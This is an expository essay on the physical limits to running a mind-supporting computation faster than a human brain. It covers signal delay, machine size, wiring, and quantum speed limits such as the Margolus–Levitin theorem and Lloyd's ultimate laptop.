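# Physical limits on how fast a mind-supporting computation can run

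## What it means for a mind to run faster

The speed of a human brain depends on its biology. If a computer could carry out the same processing, the speed would depend on the machine instead, and a mind on suitable hardware might do a year of thinking in minutes or seconds. Physics limits how much faster the mind could run, because signals take time to travel, matter needs energy to change state, and computing produces heat.

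In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that a brain a million times as fast as a human one should be physically possible, without shrinking it or rewriting its software. Such a brain would do a year of human thinking in 31 seconds. They point out that the fastest neurons on record fire about 1,000 times a second, and that the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres per second, half a millionth of the speed of light. Much higher speeds are physically possible in both cases. Their argument doesn't cover how much energy the faster brain would use or how it would get rid of the heat.

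### Speed superintelligence and whole brain emulation

Bostrom calls a mind of this kind a speed superintelligence. The reference entry *Speed superintelligence*, which draws on his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defines it as a system with the abilities of a typical human mind but a far higher speed. The writer Vernor Vinge, who called the same thing "weak superintelligence" in 1993, asked whether a dog's mind would ever arrive at a human insight after running at very high speed for a thousand years.

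The simplest example of a faster mind would be a whole brain emulation on fast hardware, Bostrom writes in a passage reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024). *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes scanning one particular brain in detail, then building a software model faithful enough to behave essentially as that brain would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of the brain's behaviour at some chosen level of detail, from simulation, which need only match the outputs. Its example of a simulation is a language model that has learned from someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely make one up. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and in 2025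 complete wiring diagrams at the level of single synapses existed only for small animals such as the fruit fly.

Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formal definition, and speed turns out to be a free variable in it. A brain has a state x(t), and a rule f turns that state and the current input I into the next state:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

An emulation is a machine whose update rule matches f. The t in the formula counts steps without fixing how long each one lasts, so a successful emulation may run faster or slower than the original. A faster emulation that watches the world through a camera still receives its input at the world's pace, so the world will seem to it to have slowed down. A very fast mind would therefore gain most on work that consists of thinking, or in a virtual environment that runs as fast as it does.

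Whether such a program would be conscious is a separate question. We assume throughout that a computation that supports a mind still supports the same mind when all its steps speed up by the same factor.

### The acceleration factor

The acceleration factor, k, is the number of seconds of brain-equivalent activity that a system completes in one second of clock time. A human brain has k = 1. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a subjective year takes about 31.6 million/k seconds of clock time.

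| k | Clock time for one subjective year | Subjective time in one clock second | Clock time for one millisecond of brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 9 hours | 17 minutes | 1 microsecond |
| 10^6 | 32 seconds | 11.6 days | 1 nanosecond |
| 10^9 | 0.03 seconds | 32 years | 1 picosecond |

Bostrom overstates the effect when he imagines a mind at k = 10,000 watching a friend's teacup fall towards the carpet over several hours. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would seem like 75 minutes to that mind.

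The factor k measures how fast the mind's basic computations run, not how fast time seems to pass. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of a stimulant drug, which may make a person's thoughts race while the basic computations in the neurons probably run at about their usual speed, so k stays at 1.

Nor can one find k by dividing a chip's clock rate by a neuron's firing rate. Suppose a machine has to carry out N steps, one after another, to reproduce one millisecond of brain activity, and each step takes τ seconds. Then

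k = 0.001 / (N × τ)

With steps of one nanosecond, k is a million if one step is enough to simulate a millisecond of brain activity, and 1,000 if the model needs a thousand steps. N depends on how fine the model has to be. Zanichelli and colleagues rank brain models by time resolution. Their finest level is microseconds or less, for models that capture fast processes inside cells. A model that advances one microsecond at a time needs at least a thousand updates per millisecond. Nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation requires, so N is uncertain by a large factor.

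All parts of the system also have to speed up together. Distant regions of the brain synchronise their activity, and *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* (Liewald, Miller and colleagues, 2014) cites evidence that this synchrony depends on how long signals take to pass between them. If a machine ran every model neuron a million times faster but left the delays between neurons unchanged, it would be running a different process, which might not support a mind.

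For an AI system that does not copy a brain, k is less precisely defined. The best one can do is compare how long the system and a person take to do the same task.

### Serial speed and throughput

A computer that can produce a million seconds of brain-equivalent activity every second could run one mind at k = 10^6 or a million copies of it at k = 1. Both arrangements have the same throughput, the total number of operations per second. But the single fast mind has a million times the serial speed, which is the pace of one chain of steps that each depend on the one before. If a problem takes one thinker a year because every step builds on the last, the fast mind finishes it in 32 seconds, while the million copies still need the full year because none of them can start a step until the previous one is done.

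*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group commentary on Bostrom's book, gives the more everyday example of searching for a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching in parallel would be only slightly faster than one. Groups also lose time to communication, although the commentary notes that they may benefit from their members' different knowledge and approaches.

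Most real work is partly sequential and partly divisible. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of a task must be done in sequence and the rest divides evenly, ten copies finish in 19% of the original time, and no number of copies can finish in less than 10%. A data centre full of human-level workers running at ordinary speed may therefore have enormous throughput and still have k = 1.

Throughput still matters for a fast mind. The brain does a vast amount of work in parallel, and a machine that runs the same computation k times as fast has to do k times as much work per second.

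### The brain's reference figures

A neuron's electrical pulse lasts 0.5 to 2 milliseconds, according to *“Knowing It Before Blocking It,” the ABCD of the Peripheral Nerves*, and the cell cannot fire another until it ends. This limits the neuron to at most 500 to 2,000 pulses a second, depending on how long its pulse lasts. Maxima measured in the human cortex mostly fall near the bottom of that range or below it. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016), in *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, applied increasingly strong currents to 92 fast-spiking neurons, a type of inhibitory cell, in slices of cortex from surgical patients. The average maximum was 338 pulses a second over half a second of firing, and 453 a second when calculated from the shortest gap between two pulses. One cell reached 856 by the second measure.

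Those are specialised cells firing at their fastest. For ordinary activity, Zanichelli and colleagues report that energy budgets for the rodent cortex assume an average of about 4 pulses a second. The average rate is the one to use when estimating the brain's throughput, which counts everything the brain does. Serial speed depends instead on how soon one neuron can affect the next, which takes milliseconds even in a brain where most cells are quiet most of the time.

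Sandberg's review of the physics of very large computers, *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999), uses a round figure of 10^-3 seconds for the neural cycle and hundreds of milliseconds for the timescale on which the mind acts as a whole. A quick human decision can therefore include only a few hundred neural steps in sequence, so the brain's power must come mainly from processing in parallel.

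*Preclinical Evidence for the Role of Botulinum Neurotoxin A (BoNT/A)*, a review of treatments for nerve injury, gives speeds of up to 120 metres per second for nerve fibres insulated with myelin and 0.5 to 10 metres per second for fibres without it. The top speed is a poor guide to the brain, because speed in myelinated fibres rises roughly in proportion to thickness and the brain's fibres are thin. Liewald and colleagues measured fibres in the white matter of three human brains and found diameters from 0.16 to 9 micrometres, with most averages below 1. Fibres thicker than 15 micrometres occur elsewhere in the human body, such as in the spinal cord.

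Sandberg takes the brain's length scale to be 0.1 metres and its signal speed to be about 100 metres per second, so a signal crosses the brain in about a millisecond. The same trip takes ten milliseconds along a fibre that conducts at 10 metres per second.

Zanichelli and colleagues put the volume of the human brain at 1,200 cubic centimetres, a little under the common round figure of 1,400. Spheres of those volumes are about 13 and 14 centimetres across, so the choice makes little difference to estimates of distance. The usual figure for the brain's power is about 20 watts.

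### Energy, heat and information

Energy, in joules, is the capacity to do work, and power, in watts, is the number of joules a system uses per second. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 630 million joules in a year, or 175 kilowatt-hours. If a machine used exactly as much energy on each step of thought as the brain does, a subjective year at k = 10^6 would still require 175 kilowatt-hours, but the machine would have to draw all of it in 32 seconds, at a power of 20 million watts. On this assumption, a given thought needs the same energy at any speed, while the power grows in proportion to k.

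Nearly all the power a brain or an ordinary computer draws becomes heat, the energy of the disordered motion of atoms. Heat flows by itself only from a higher temperature to a lower one, so a machine without refrigeration must be hotter than its surroundings to lose heat to them. Physicists measure temperature in kelvins above absolute zero, and room temperature is about 300 kelvins.

A machine can hold energy without dissipating it, that is, without turning it into heat. Quantum limits on speed depend on the energy a system holds, while cooling problems depend on the energy it dissipates. A pendulum keeps most of its energy from one swing to the next, whereas a brake turns motion into heat. Sandberg makes the same distinction for very fast switches, which need a certain energy to keep quantum noise from disrupting them but need not lose that energy each time they switch.

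Entropy connects heat with information. Sandberg describes it as the logarithm of the number of states a system could be in, given what an observer can see of it on the large scale. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system never falls. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities, such as whether a memory cell holds 0 or 1. When a computer resets the cell to 0 regardless of what it held, the number of possible states drops from two to one, so the cell's entropy falls. The entropy of something else has to rise by at least as much, and in practice the cell's surroundings take up heat. The smallest amount of heat that satisfies the second law is the Landauer bound.

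Signal delay is the first limit on k. A machine that processes faster but stays the same size spends a growing share of its steps waiting for messages. Quantum limits come next, and they restrict how fast matter can change state based on the energy it contains. The Landauer bound sets the minimum heat released by erasing information, and the gap between that minimum and the energy the brain actually uses affects how much faster a machine could run on the same power. The heat a machine produces has to leave through its surface. Reversible computing can avoid part of that heat by not erasing information, but it is slower.

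## Signal delay and the size of the machine

No signal travels faster than light, so one part of a machine cannot respond to another until light has had time to cross the distance between them. Faster processors complete more steps during that delay but do not shorten it.

Sandberg measures the problem with the delay ratio, S:

S = length / (signal speed × step time)

The length is the distance across the system, and the step time is how long one part takes to complete one step of local processing. S is therefore the number of steps one part completes while a signal crosses the system. Sandberg's round figures for the brain are a length of 0.1 metres, a signal speed of 100 metres per second and a step time of one millisecond, which give an S of 1.

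He gives the microprocessors of 1999 an S of 0.001 to 0.01 and notes that delays were becoming a bigger problem. In a later essay, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, he gives a chip an S of 0.3, assuming nanosecond steps and signals that travel at a tenth of light speed. In the same essay, he widens the brain's range to between 0.1 and 10, because delays between brain regions vary from a few milliseconds to about 100.

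His value of S for the Internet, about 3, holds only at a human pace, with steps of one millisecond. He takes a length of 1,000 kilometres and signals close to light speed, so a signal takes about 3 milliseconds to cross it. For a processor with nanosecond steps, S is about 3 million.

### The bound on the acceleration factor

Suppose a machine of length L, with signal speed v, takes time t to do the work of one neural step. That work may fill many clock cycles. Write L_b, v_b and t_b for the same quantities in the brain, so that k = t_b / t. If the machine has the same delay ratio as the brain, then

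L / (v × t) = L_b / (v_b × t_b)

and therefore

k = (v / v_b) × (L_b / L)

Both step times have dropped out. However fast its processors are, the machine can raise k only with faster signals or a smaller size.

For a machine to run k times as fast as the brain, every signal delay must shrink by at least a factor of k, so a signal that takes one millisecond in the brain must take no more than 1/k milliseconds in the machine. The machine can hold a signal that arrives early until it is due. If a signal arrives late, the receiving part must either wait, which lowers k, or continue without it and compute something the brain would not have computed.

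Light crosses a machine 0.1 metres across in 0.33 nanoseconds, so if signals travel at light speed and S is 1, a step takes at least that long. The brain's step is one millisecond, so k is at most about 3 million, and a subjective year takes at least about 10 seconds. The table repeats the calculation for slower signals and for a machine one centimetre across.

| Signal speed | Shortest step, 10 cm machine | Largest k | Shortest step, 1 cm machine | Largest k |
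|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light speed | 0.33 ns | 3 million | 0.033 ns | 30 million |
| Half light speed | 0.67 ns | 1.5 million | 0.067 ns | 15 million |
| A tenth of light speed | 3.3 ns | 300,000 | 0.33 ns | 3 million |

Signals on today's circuit boards typically travel at half the speed of light, according to *Scales*, a chapter of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which imagines a society of emulated minds. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, gives 70% of light speed for optical fibre. Faster signalling could therefore reduce delay by a factor of two compared with circuit boards, and perhaps ten compared with the wires inside a chip, but any larger reduction has to come from making the machine smaller.

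### Which of the brain's delays to match

*Scales* uses the same reasoning to get a much wider range of speedups for a brain-sized machine, from one million to 300 million times. It divides half the speed of light by the speeds of human nerve fibres, which range from 0.5 to 120 metres per second, so the result depends on which fibres the machine has to match.

Sandberg's 100 metres per second is close to the top speed of any human nerve, and most signals inside the brain are far slower. Van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, timed these signals in 74 epilepsy patients who had electrodes on the surface of the brain. They stimulated one spot with a brief electrical pulse and recorded when the first response peaked at other spots along the same fibre bundle. In adults this took 20 to 30 milliseconds, or 3 to 6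 metres per second over the long bundles. The timing includes the reaction of the receiving cells, so the fibres must be somewhat faster.

Ruthig, Edler von der Planitz and colleagues (2025) found similar speeds by a different method in *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons*. They measured about 400,000 fibres from five donated brains under an electron microscope and calculated each fibre's speed from its thickness and insulation. The median was 3.4 metres per second in the corpus callosum, the bundle that joins the two halves of the brain, and 2.7 in the short fibres just beneath the cortex. At 2.7 metres per second, a signal takes 14.8 milliseconds to travel the 4 centimetres from the motor cortex to the neighbouring area for touch. Crossing a synapse, the junction between two neurons, takes only about one millisecond. If the step is one millisecond,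 S is about 15 for that trip and 20 to 30 for the longer ones.

If a brain-sized machine with light-speed signals had to match only these typical signals, k would be 50 to 100 million, which is higher than Sandberg's figures allow. But the machine also has to match the fastest connections. The thickest fibres that Liewald and colleagues found in human white matter measured 9 micrometres. *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* (Wen and Chklovskii, 2005) uses a speed of about 5 metres per second for each micrometre of thickness, so those fibres would conduct at roughly 45 metres per second. To match them, a brain-sized machine would have to keep k below about 7 million, unless its designers moved the regions that those fibres connect closer together. Three million is therefore a cautious limit for a brain-sized machine, and a k well above 100 million requires a smaller one.

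### How large a mind can be at a given speed

The same calculation also gives a maximum size for a mind running at a given speed. Because the human mind acts as a whole only over hundreds of milliseconds, Sandberg calculates that a human-like mind running at normal speed could stretch about 30,000 kilometres, the distance light travels in 100 milliseconds, before signal delay began to slow it down. That is more than twice the diameter of the Earth. For a mind running k times as fast, the maximum size would be divided by k.

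This test is a hundred times looser than keeping S at 1. Under this test, a signal can take 100 milliseconds of the mind's own time to cross the machine, compared with Sandberg's figure of one millisecond for the brain. The measured delays of 20 to 30 milliseconds fall between the two.

| k | Largest machine if a crossing may take 1 ms of the mind's time | Largest machine if it may take 100 ms |
|---|---|---|
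| 1 | 300 km | 30,000 km |
| 1,000 | 300 m | 30 km |
| 10^6 | 30 cm | 30 m |
| 10^9 | 0.3 mm | 3 cm |

For a spherical machine of radius R, the longest trip is the diameter, 2R. If a signal has to make that trip within one step of length t, R must be less than ct/2, where c is the speed of light. If a reply has to come back within the same step, R must be less than ct/4. Sandberg calculates in his later essay that nanosecond steps restrict the radius to centimetres and femtosecond steps (10^-15 seconds) to about a tenth of a micrometre. A computer with a radius of 6,000 kilometres, nearly that of the Earth, could synchronize all its parts at most 25 times a second.

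In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sets a different condition, that a signal must be able to travel between any two parts of the system and back in under 10 milliseconds. The passage appears in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. With nerve fibres that carry signals at 120 metres per second, the largest brain that meets this condition is a sphere 60 centimetres across, with a volume of 0.11 cubic metres. Bostrom gives the largest electronic system as 6.1 × 10^17 cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet. His text mentions signals at the speed of light, but this volume corresponds to signals at about 70% of that speed, as in optical fibre. At full light speed, the volume would be about three times as large.

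Bostrom's dwarf-planet-sized mind has more hardware than a brain but runs no faster. Running the same mind a million times faster would cut the time allowed for a signal's round trip from 10 milliseconds to 10 nanoseconds, and the sphere would have to shrink from about 1,000 kilometres across to about one metre. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a designer has to trade the machine's size against the mind's speed.

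At k = 10^9, light travels 30 centimetres in each second of the mind's time. A signal would therefore need about a full subjective second to cross a desktop computer case, compared with 20 to 30 milliseconds to cross an adult brain. To match the brain, the machine would have to be less than a centimetre across. Jacob Cannell's essay *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* concludes that the core of a mind at that speed would have to fit into a desktop case to make decisions as a single unit, but it mistakenly has light travelling 300 centimetres per subjective second.

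### Component size and wiring

A machine a tenth as wide has a thousandth of the volume, but it must still hold the same mind. The human brain has slightly fewer than 100 billion neurons. In a cube one centimetre on a side, each neuron would get a space about 2 micrometres wide. Wen and Chklovskii's figures imply at least a thousand synapses per neuron, so each synapse would get at most about 215 nanometres, or roughly a thousand atoms across. The machine would have to fit the synapse's stored state, the circuits that update it and their wiring into that space.

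Storage alone could in principle be much denser. Sandberg cites an estimate by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler that a molecular memory might need about 10 atoms per bit, or 5 × 10^21 bits per cubic centimetre. Cannell assumes that a mind takes up 10^14 bytes, which at Drexler's density would fit in a cube about 0.05 millimetres wide. With S at 1, such a cube could run at a k of 5 or 6 billion, but it would have no room for processors or wires. A working machine built from the same materials would therefore have to be larger and slower.

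Wires take up room in proportion to their length, and Wen and Chklovskii show how this sets a minimum size. They model a brain in which each of n neurons sends one long fibre, of width d, across the brain's length L. Together the fibres fill a volume of about n × L × d². The brain must be at least that large, and its volume is roughly L³, so

L ≥ d × √n

With wires 0.1 micrometres wide, a machine with the 10 billion neurons of the human neocortex would have a length L of one centimetre. Wires half as wide would allow a machine half as long, and k could double.

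Thinner fibres would not shorten signal delays in the brain. Signals travel along an insulated fibre at a speed proportional to its width, so a brain with thinner fibres would be smaller, but its signals would be slower by the same factor. The crossing time therefore doesn't depend on fibre width, and Wen and Chklovskii estimate it at about 20 milliseconds for the human neocortex. They consider their estimates accurate only to within a factor of ten, but this one agrees well with the delays that van Blooijs and colleagues later measured. Thinner wires would shorten the delays in a machine only if signals travelled through them as fast as before.

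The machine could also save space by letting many neurons share a wire. The average neuron fires only a few times a second, so even at k = 10^7 it would send tens of millions of pulses a second, and a fast link could carry pulses from many neurons. But each pulse would then need a label identifying its source and might have to queue, which would add to the delay.

Brains save wiring mainly by leaving most pairs of neurons unconnected. If every neuron in the human cortex could connect directly to every other, the extra fibres would push the neurons so far apart that signals would take seconds to arrive. Wen and Chklovskii calculate that only about 10,000 neurons, roughly the number in a small cylinder of cortex called a cortical column, can all have direct access to one another with delays of around a millisecond. Even with sparse connections, long-distance wiring takes up a larger share of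 bigger brains. White matter, which is mostly this wiring, makes up about a third of the cerebrum in small primates and 48% in humans, according to *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*. Bigger brains also have fewer long-range connections for their size, so signals take longer routes through them.

Sandberg's imaginary planet-sized computer, Zeus, is a sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres. Its processing nodes are 0.3 millimetres wide, so light crosses one in a picosecond, the time allowed for one computational step. Each node has about 100 links, each 0.1 micrometres wide. Only one link in a hundred is long, but the long links take up about 2,200 times as much room as the nodes. Sandberg finds that the most compact arrangement resembles a cortex, with a 1,350-metre-thick layer of nodes at the surface and links filling the interior.

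Links dominate the volume of a large machine because their volume grows faster than that of the nodes. A sphere with twice the radius has room for eight times as many nodes, but their long links are also twice as long, so the links need sixteen times the space. In a brain-sized sphere of the same nodes, the long links would take up less than a ten-thousandth as much room as the nodes. However, the sphere would hold only about 19 million nodes, so each would have to do the work of some 5,000 neurons. To give every neuron its own processor, the nodes would have to be much smaller, and the wiring would again take up a large part of the machine. Cooling channels push the parts even further apart.

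### Whether the delay ratio can change

All these limits on k assume that the machine keeps the brain's delay ratio. If a machine 10 centimetres across did not keep that ratio and ran its neurons at k = 10^9, its signals would still take 0.33 nanoseconds to cross it, which is a third of a second of the mind's own time. It would resemble a brain whose nerve fibres conduct at 0.3 metres per second, at most a tenth of the adult speeds that van Blooijs and colleagues measured.

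Human development shows that a mind can tolerate some change in its signal delays. Van Blooijs and colleagues found signal speeds of 1.5 to 3 metres per second in children, who plainly have working minds. These speeds are about half the adult figures, and delays kept falling until at least the age of 30. But the change is only twofold and takes decades, so the brain has time to adjust its connections. If a machine changed every delay overnight, the mind would not have that time.

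*The brain timewise*, a review of timing in brain function, reports that the frequencies of brain rhythms stay much the same across mammals whose brains differ 17,000-fold in volume, or about 26-fold in length. Signals have further to go in a large brain, and *Scaling in Colloidal and Biological Networks* explains that thicker, better insulated fibres make up for the distance by carrying them faster. Such fibres take up a lot of space and use a lot of energy, so their presence suggests that large brains benefit from keeping delays short.

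The evidence is not conclusive, because the steady rhythms may have other causes. *The brain timewise* mentions two that are similar across mammals, the built-in properties of neurons and the speed at which muscles contract. Also, one important rhythm, the theta rhythm of the hippocampus (a structure involved in memory), slows down with size. It runs at about 5 to 12 cycles a second in mice and rats but 3 to 7 in cats and primates, according to *A learning-evoked slow-oscillatory architecture paces population activity for offline reactivation*.

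*Lifespan development of EEG alpha and aperiodic component sources* (Garcia Reyes, Areces Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) fitted a model of the cortex to recordings of electrical brain activity from 1,965 people aged 5 to 100. People with longer estimated signal delays tended to have a slower alpha rhythm, which normally runs at 7 to 13 cycles a second. The model inferred these delays; they were not measured directly, and the correlation doesn't show that they caused the slower rhythm. It is consistent with theoretical work in which changing a network's delays changes its patterns of activity.

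For a whole brain emulation, the delays are best treated as part of the computation, so the limit on k applies. A mind designed for the machine need not have the same delay ratio as a brain. It could tolerate a much higher S if its distant parts rarely needed to exchange results.

### Fast modules under slower coordination

Sandberg proposes that a mind could cope with long delays by dividing itself into modules, and he argues that the human brain already works this way. Low-level systems handle most perception and movement quickly on their own, while slower high-level systems step in only when needed. People still experience themselves as a single mind despite the delays, even after the corpus callosum has been cut. Sandberg conjectures that a much larger mind could add more levels, each slower than the one beneath it, and remain unified.

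Neuroscience gives the idea some support. *The brain and its time* describes how regions of the human brain differ in the timescales of their activity, and other primates show a similar pattern. *A learning-evoked slow-oscillatory architecture* describes a rhythm of about two cycles a second in the human medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, and suggests that such a rhythm may coordinate distant regions without delaying faster local activity. In these cases, though, the slow level is only tens or hundreds of times slower than a neuron. Zeus has an S of 4 × 10^10, so one of its nodes would complete 40 billion steps while a signal crossed the planet. Brains provide no evidence that a mind could stay unified across a gap that large.

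A modular mind also has no single acceleration factor. Suppose a machine 10 metres across is made of one-centimetre modules that each run at k = 30 million. Light takes 33 nanoseconds to cross it. Suppose also that a thought takes 100 milliseconds in a brain, with 80 spent on local processing and 20 on waiting for one long-distance signal. In the machine, the local processing takes under 3 nanoseconds and the signal takes 33, so the whole thought takes about 36 nanoseconds. This is 2.8 million times faster than in the brain, less than a tenth of the speed-up inside each module. A thought that consisted almost entirely of five such crossings would run only 600,000 times faster.

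A module can complete 1,000 steps while one signal crosses this machine, whereas the corresponding part of a brain completes about 20 while a signal crosses the brain. If the module sits idle for the remaining steps, the whole machine is an accelerated brain, but long-distance signals limit its k to 600,000, even though its modules can run at a k of 30 million. If the module uses the time for further work, the system no longer does what the brain did. It might be a more capable mind than the original, but the assumption that uniform acceleration preserves a mind does not cover it.

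With enough levels, the parts might be better described as separate minds. Sandberg imagines a very large civilisation of fast computers, where the outside world seems frozen to each member. The civilisation as a whole can act only as fast as messages cross it, so it sees the world move at a convenient speed.

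## Quantum limits on how fast matter can change state

A designer can shorten signal delays by making a machine smaller, but each part still needs time to change from one state to another. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum for that time, and the more energy the part has, the shorter the minimum.

### Bremermann's limit

Hans Bremermann conjectured in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962) that no machine or living thing can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second for each gram of its mass. His argument combines Einstein's E = mc², which gives the total energy of a machine of mass m, with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. He took the principle to mean that measuring an energy to within ΔE takes a time of at least h/ΔE, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds.

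If the machine stores each bit as the presence or absence of a small packet of energy and must read all the bits within a time Δt, it cannot detect packets smaller than h/Δt. Its total energy, mc², therefore divides into at most mc²Δt/h readable packets, so it can process at most mc²/h bits per second. For one kilogram this is 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second, the usual modern value of Bremermann's limit. Bremermann's own figure is slightly higher because he rounded up.

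Bremermann used the limit to show that faster computers would not make exhaustive search practical. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could process at most about 10^93 bits. Even this very generous bound is far below the number of possible sequences of moves in chess, which is about 10^120.

The weak point in Bremermann's argument was his reading of the uncertainty principle. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calls it a fallacy that measuring energy precisely must take a long time. Read correctly, the principle limits how quickly a system can change into a distinguishably different state. *100±Δt Years of Quantum Uncertainty* (2026), a review, likewise separates quantum speed limits, which concern the time a change takes, from uncertainty relations, which concern incompatible measurements. Bremermann offered only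 a "conjecture" and admitted that his argument left parts of the problem unexplored.

### The Margolus–Levitin theorem

In 1998, Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved an exact bound that does not depend on measurement. A system with average energy E needs at least

t = h / 4E

to move from its present state to an orthogonal one. E is the energy above the ground state, the lowest energy the system can have.

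Two states are orthogonal if a suitable measurement can always tell them apart, as with a bit that is certain to read 0 and one that is certain to read 1. A quantum bit moving between these two passes through states that may give either reading. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, reason that because only orthogonal states can be told apart without ambiguity, a move from one to another can count as the elementary step of a computation.

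The proof treats a quantum state as a combination of parts, each with a definite energy. Each part behaves like a clock hand that turns E_n/h times per second, where E_n is its energy. If p_n is the probability of finding the system with energy E_n, the overlap between the starting state and the state at time t is

S(t) = Σ p_n e^(−2πi E_n t/h)

At the start all the hands point the same way and S is 1. The state becomes orthogonal to the original when the hands cancel out and S is 0. Low-energy hands turn slowly, so they take longer to cancel. Margolus and Levitin apply the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which holds for all x ≥ 0, to every hand. When S is 0, its real and imaginary parts are both 0, and the inequality reduces to 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t must be at least h/4E.

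Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm had published a similar bound in 1945, h/4ΔE, where ΔE is the spread of the system's energy around its average. On its own, that bound would allow a system with low average energy to change arbitrarily fast if the spread were large enough, but the newer theorem rules this out. Both bounds apply to every system, so the change takes at least the longer of the two times.

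*Observing crossover between quantum speed limits* (2021) describes a test of both bounds on a single atom held in a trap made of light. The experimenters set the atom moving and used interference to track how far its state had changed. In one regime the Mandelstam–Tamm bound was stricter throughout, while in the other the Margolus–Levitin bound became stricter at longer times.

### Why a long computation runs at half the rate

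A system with average energy E flips fastest between two states when it is in an equal superposition of two energies, 0 and 2E. It reaches an orthogonal state after h/4E and returns to its original state after another h/4E, making 4E/h changes per second. But a computation has to pass through many different states, and Margolus and Levitin show that a long sequence of them can proceed at most at 2E/h changes per second.

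To cycle through N mutually orthogonal states at a steady rate, a system needs at least N energy levels. In the most economical case they are evenly spaced, with a gap ε between neighbours, and the system is equally likely to have any of them. The top level is then (N − 1)ε and the average is half that. A full cycle takes h/ε, so each of the N steps takes

t = ((N − 1)/N) × h/2E

The minimum time per state is h/4E when N = 2 and 0.999 × h/2E when N = 1,000. The two-state system has two states and one energy gap, whereas the longer cycle has 1,000 states and 999 gaps, so each state in the longer cycle needs almost twice as much energy. *Energy as Computing* gives the same result as a rate, 2EN/[h(N − 1)].

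The choice between formulas explains why published figures for the same kilogram of matter differ by a factor of up to four.

| Formula | Changes per second for one joule | Changes per second for one kilogram turned entirely into energy |
|---|---|---|
| Bremermann's limit, E/h | 1.5 × 10^33 | 1.36 × 10^50 |
| Long sequence of states, 2E/h | 3.0 × 10^33 | 2.7 × 10^50 |
| Single flips, 4E/h | 6.0 × 10^33 | 5.4 × 10^50 |

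### Energy held and energy spent

The theorem applies to an isolated system, whose energy stays constant while its state changes. The system must have the energy, but none of it has to turn into heat. Lloyd compares it to money that a computer borrows from a battery, invests in a logic gate and pays back after the gate has operated.

Sandberg opens his discussion of computing speed with the physicist Rolf Landauer's warning against publishing a back-of-the-envelope argument based on E = h/t. The argument claims that this equation limits the power-delay product, which is the energy a switch uses each time it operates. It takes a relation between time and the energy a system holds, and treats it as a minimum for the energy the system uses up.

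In *Energy Inference of Black-Box Quantum Computers Using Quantum Speed Limit*, Ishida and Hasegawa (2025) flipped a single quantum bit up to 500,000 times in a row on an IBM quantum processor they could access only over the internet. From the growth in total running time, they calculated that one flip takes 32 nanoseconds. The quantum speed limit implies that a flip this fast needs at least 5.2 × 10^-27 joules. Typical driving energies for such circuits are between 3.3 × 10^-27 and 3.3 × 10^-26 joules, so the processor works close to the limit. But the control signals lose all but about a millionth of their power on the way from room temperature to the chip, so the equipment has to supply far more energy than the flip requires.

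The same example shows that a machine can be close to the quantum limit and still be slow. The flip takes 32 nanoseconds because so little energy drives it. An ordinary computer has much more energy available but uses it less efficiently, which *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) attributes to the millions of electrons that each logic gate has to move. The paper also places biological information processing far below the limit, except in photosynthesis, where the absorption and transport of light energy can reach it.

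At the speeds considered so far, quantum mechanics requires very little energy. A switch that takes one nanosecond must hold at least 1.7 × 10^-25 joules, about 25,000 times less than the typical energy of random thermal motion at room temperature, so thermal noise is a much bigger problem than the quantum limit. Bremermann calculated that the quantum limit becomes the bigger problem above roughly 4 × 10^12 cycles per second at room temperature, and above about 10^10 for a machine cooled to one kelvin.

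### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd considers a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre that uses every resource physics allows. Its total energy, mc², is 9 × 10^16 joules, so by the single-flip formula it could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

The laptop's memory depends on its maximum entropy, which it could reach only by converting all its matter into radiation. Lloyd estimates this entropy by treating the contents as light in equilibrium inside a one-litre box. He compares the contents to a thermonuclear explosion, with a temperature of 5.9 × 10^8 kelvins, and calculates a memory of 2.1 × 10^31 bits.

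Dividing the operations among the bits gives each bit about 2.5 × 10^19 flips per second, or one every 4 × 10^-20 seconds. Light takes 3.3 × 10^-10 seconds to cross the ten-centimetre machine, so each bit flips nearly ten billion times before a signal can cross it. The laptop's delay ratio is about 10^10, compared with about 1 for the brain. Almost all of its 5.4 × 10^50 operations happen in parallel, in places that signals have not yet had time to travel between.

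If the laptop had to keep the brain's delay ratio, k could be at most about 3 million, as for any machine of that size. With each bit flipping once per 0.33-nanosecond step, the laptop would perform about 6 × 10^40 operations per second, which is one ten-billionth of its capacity.

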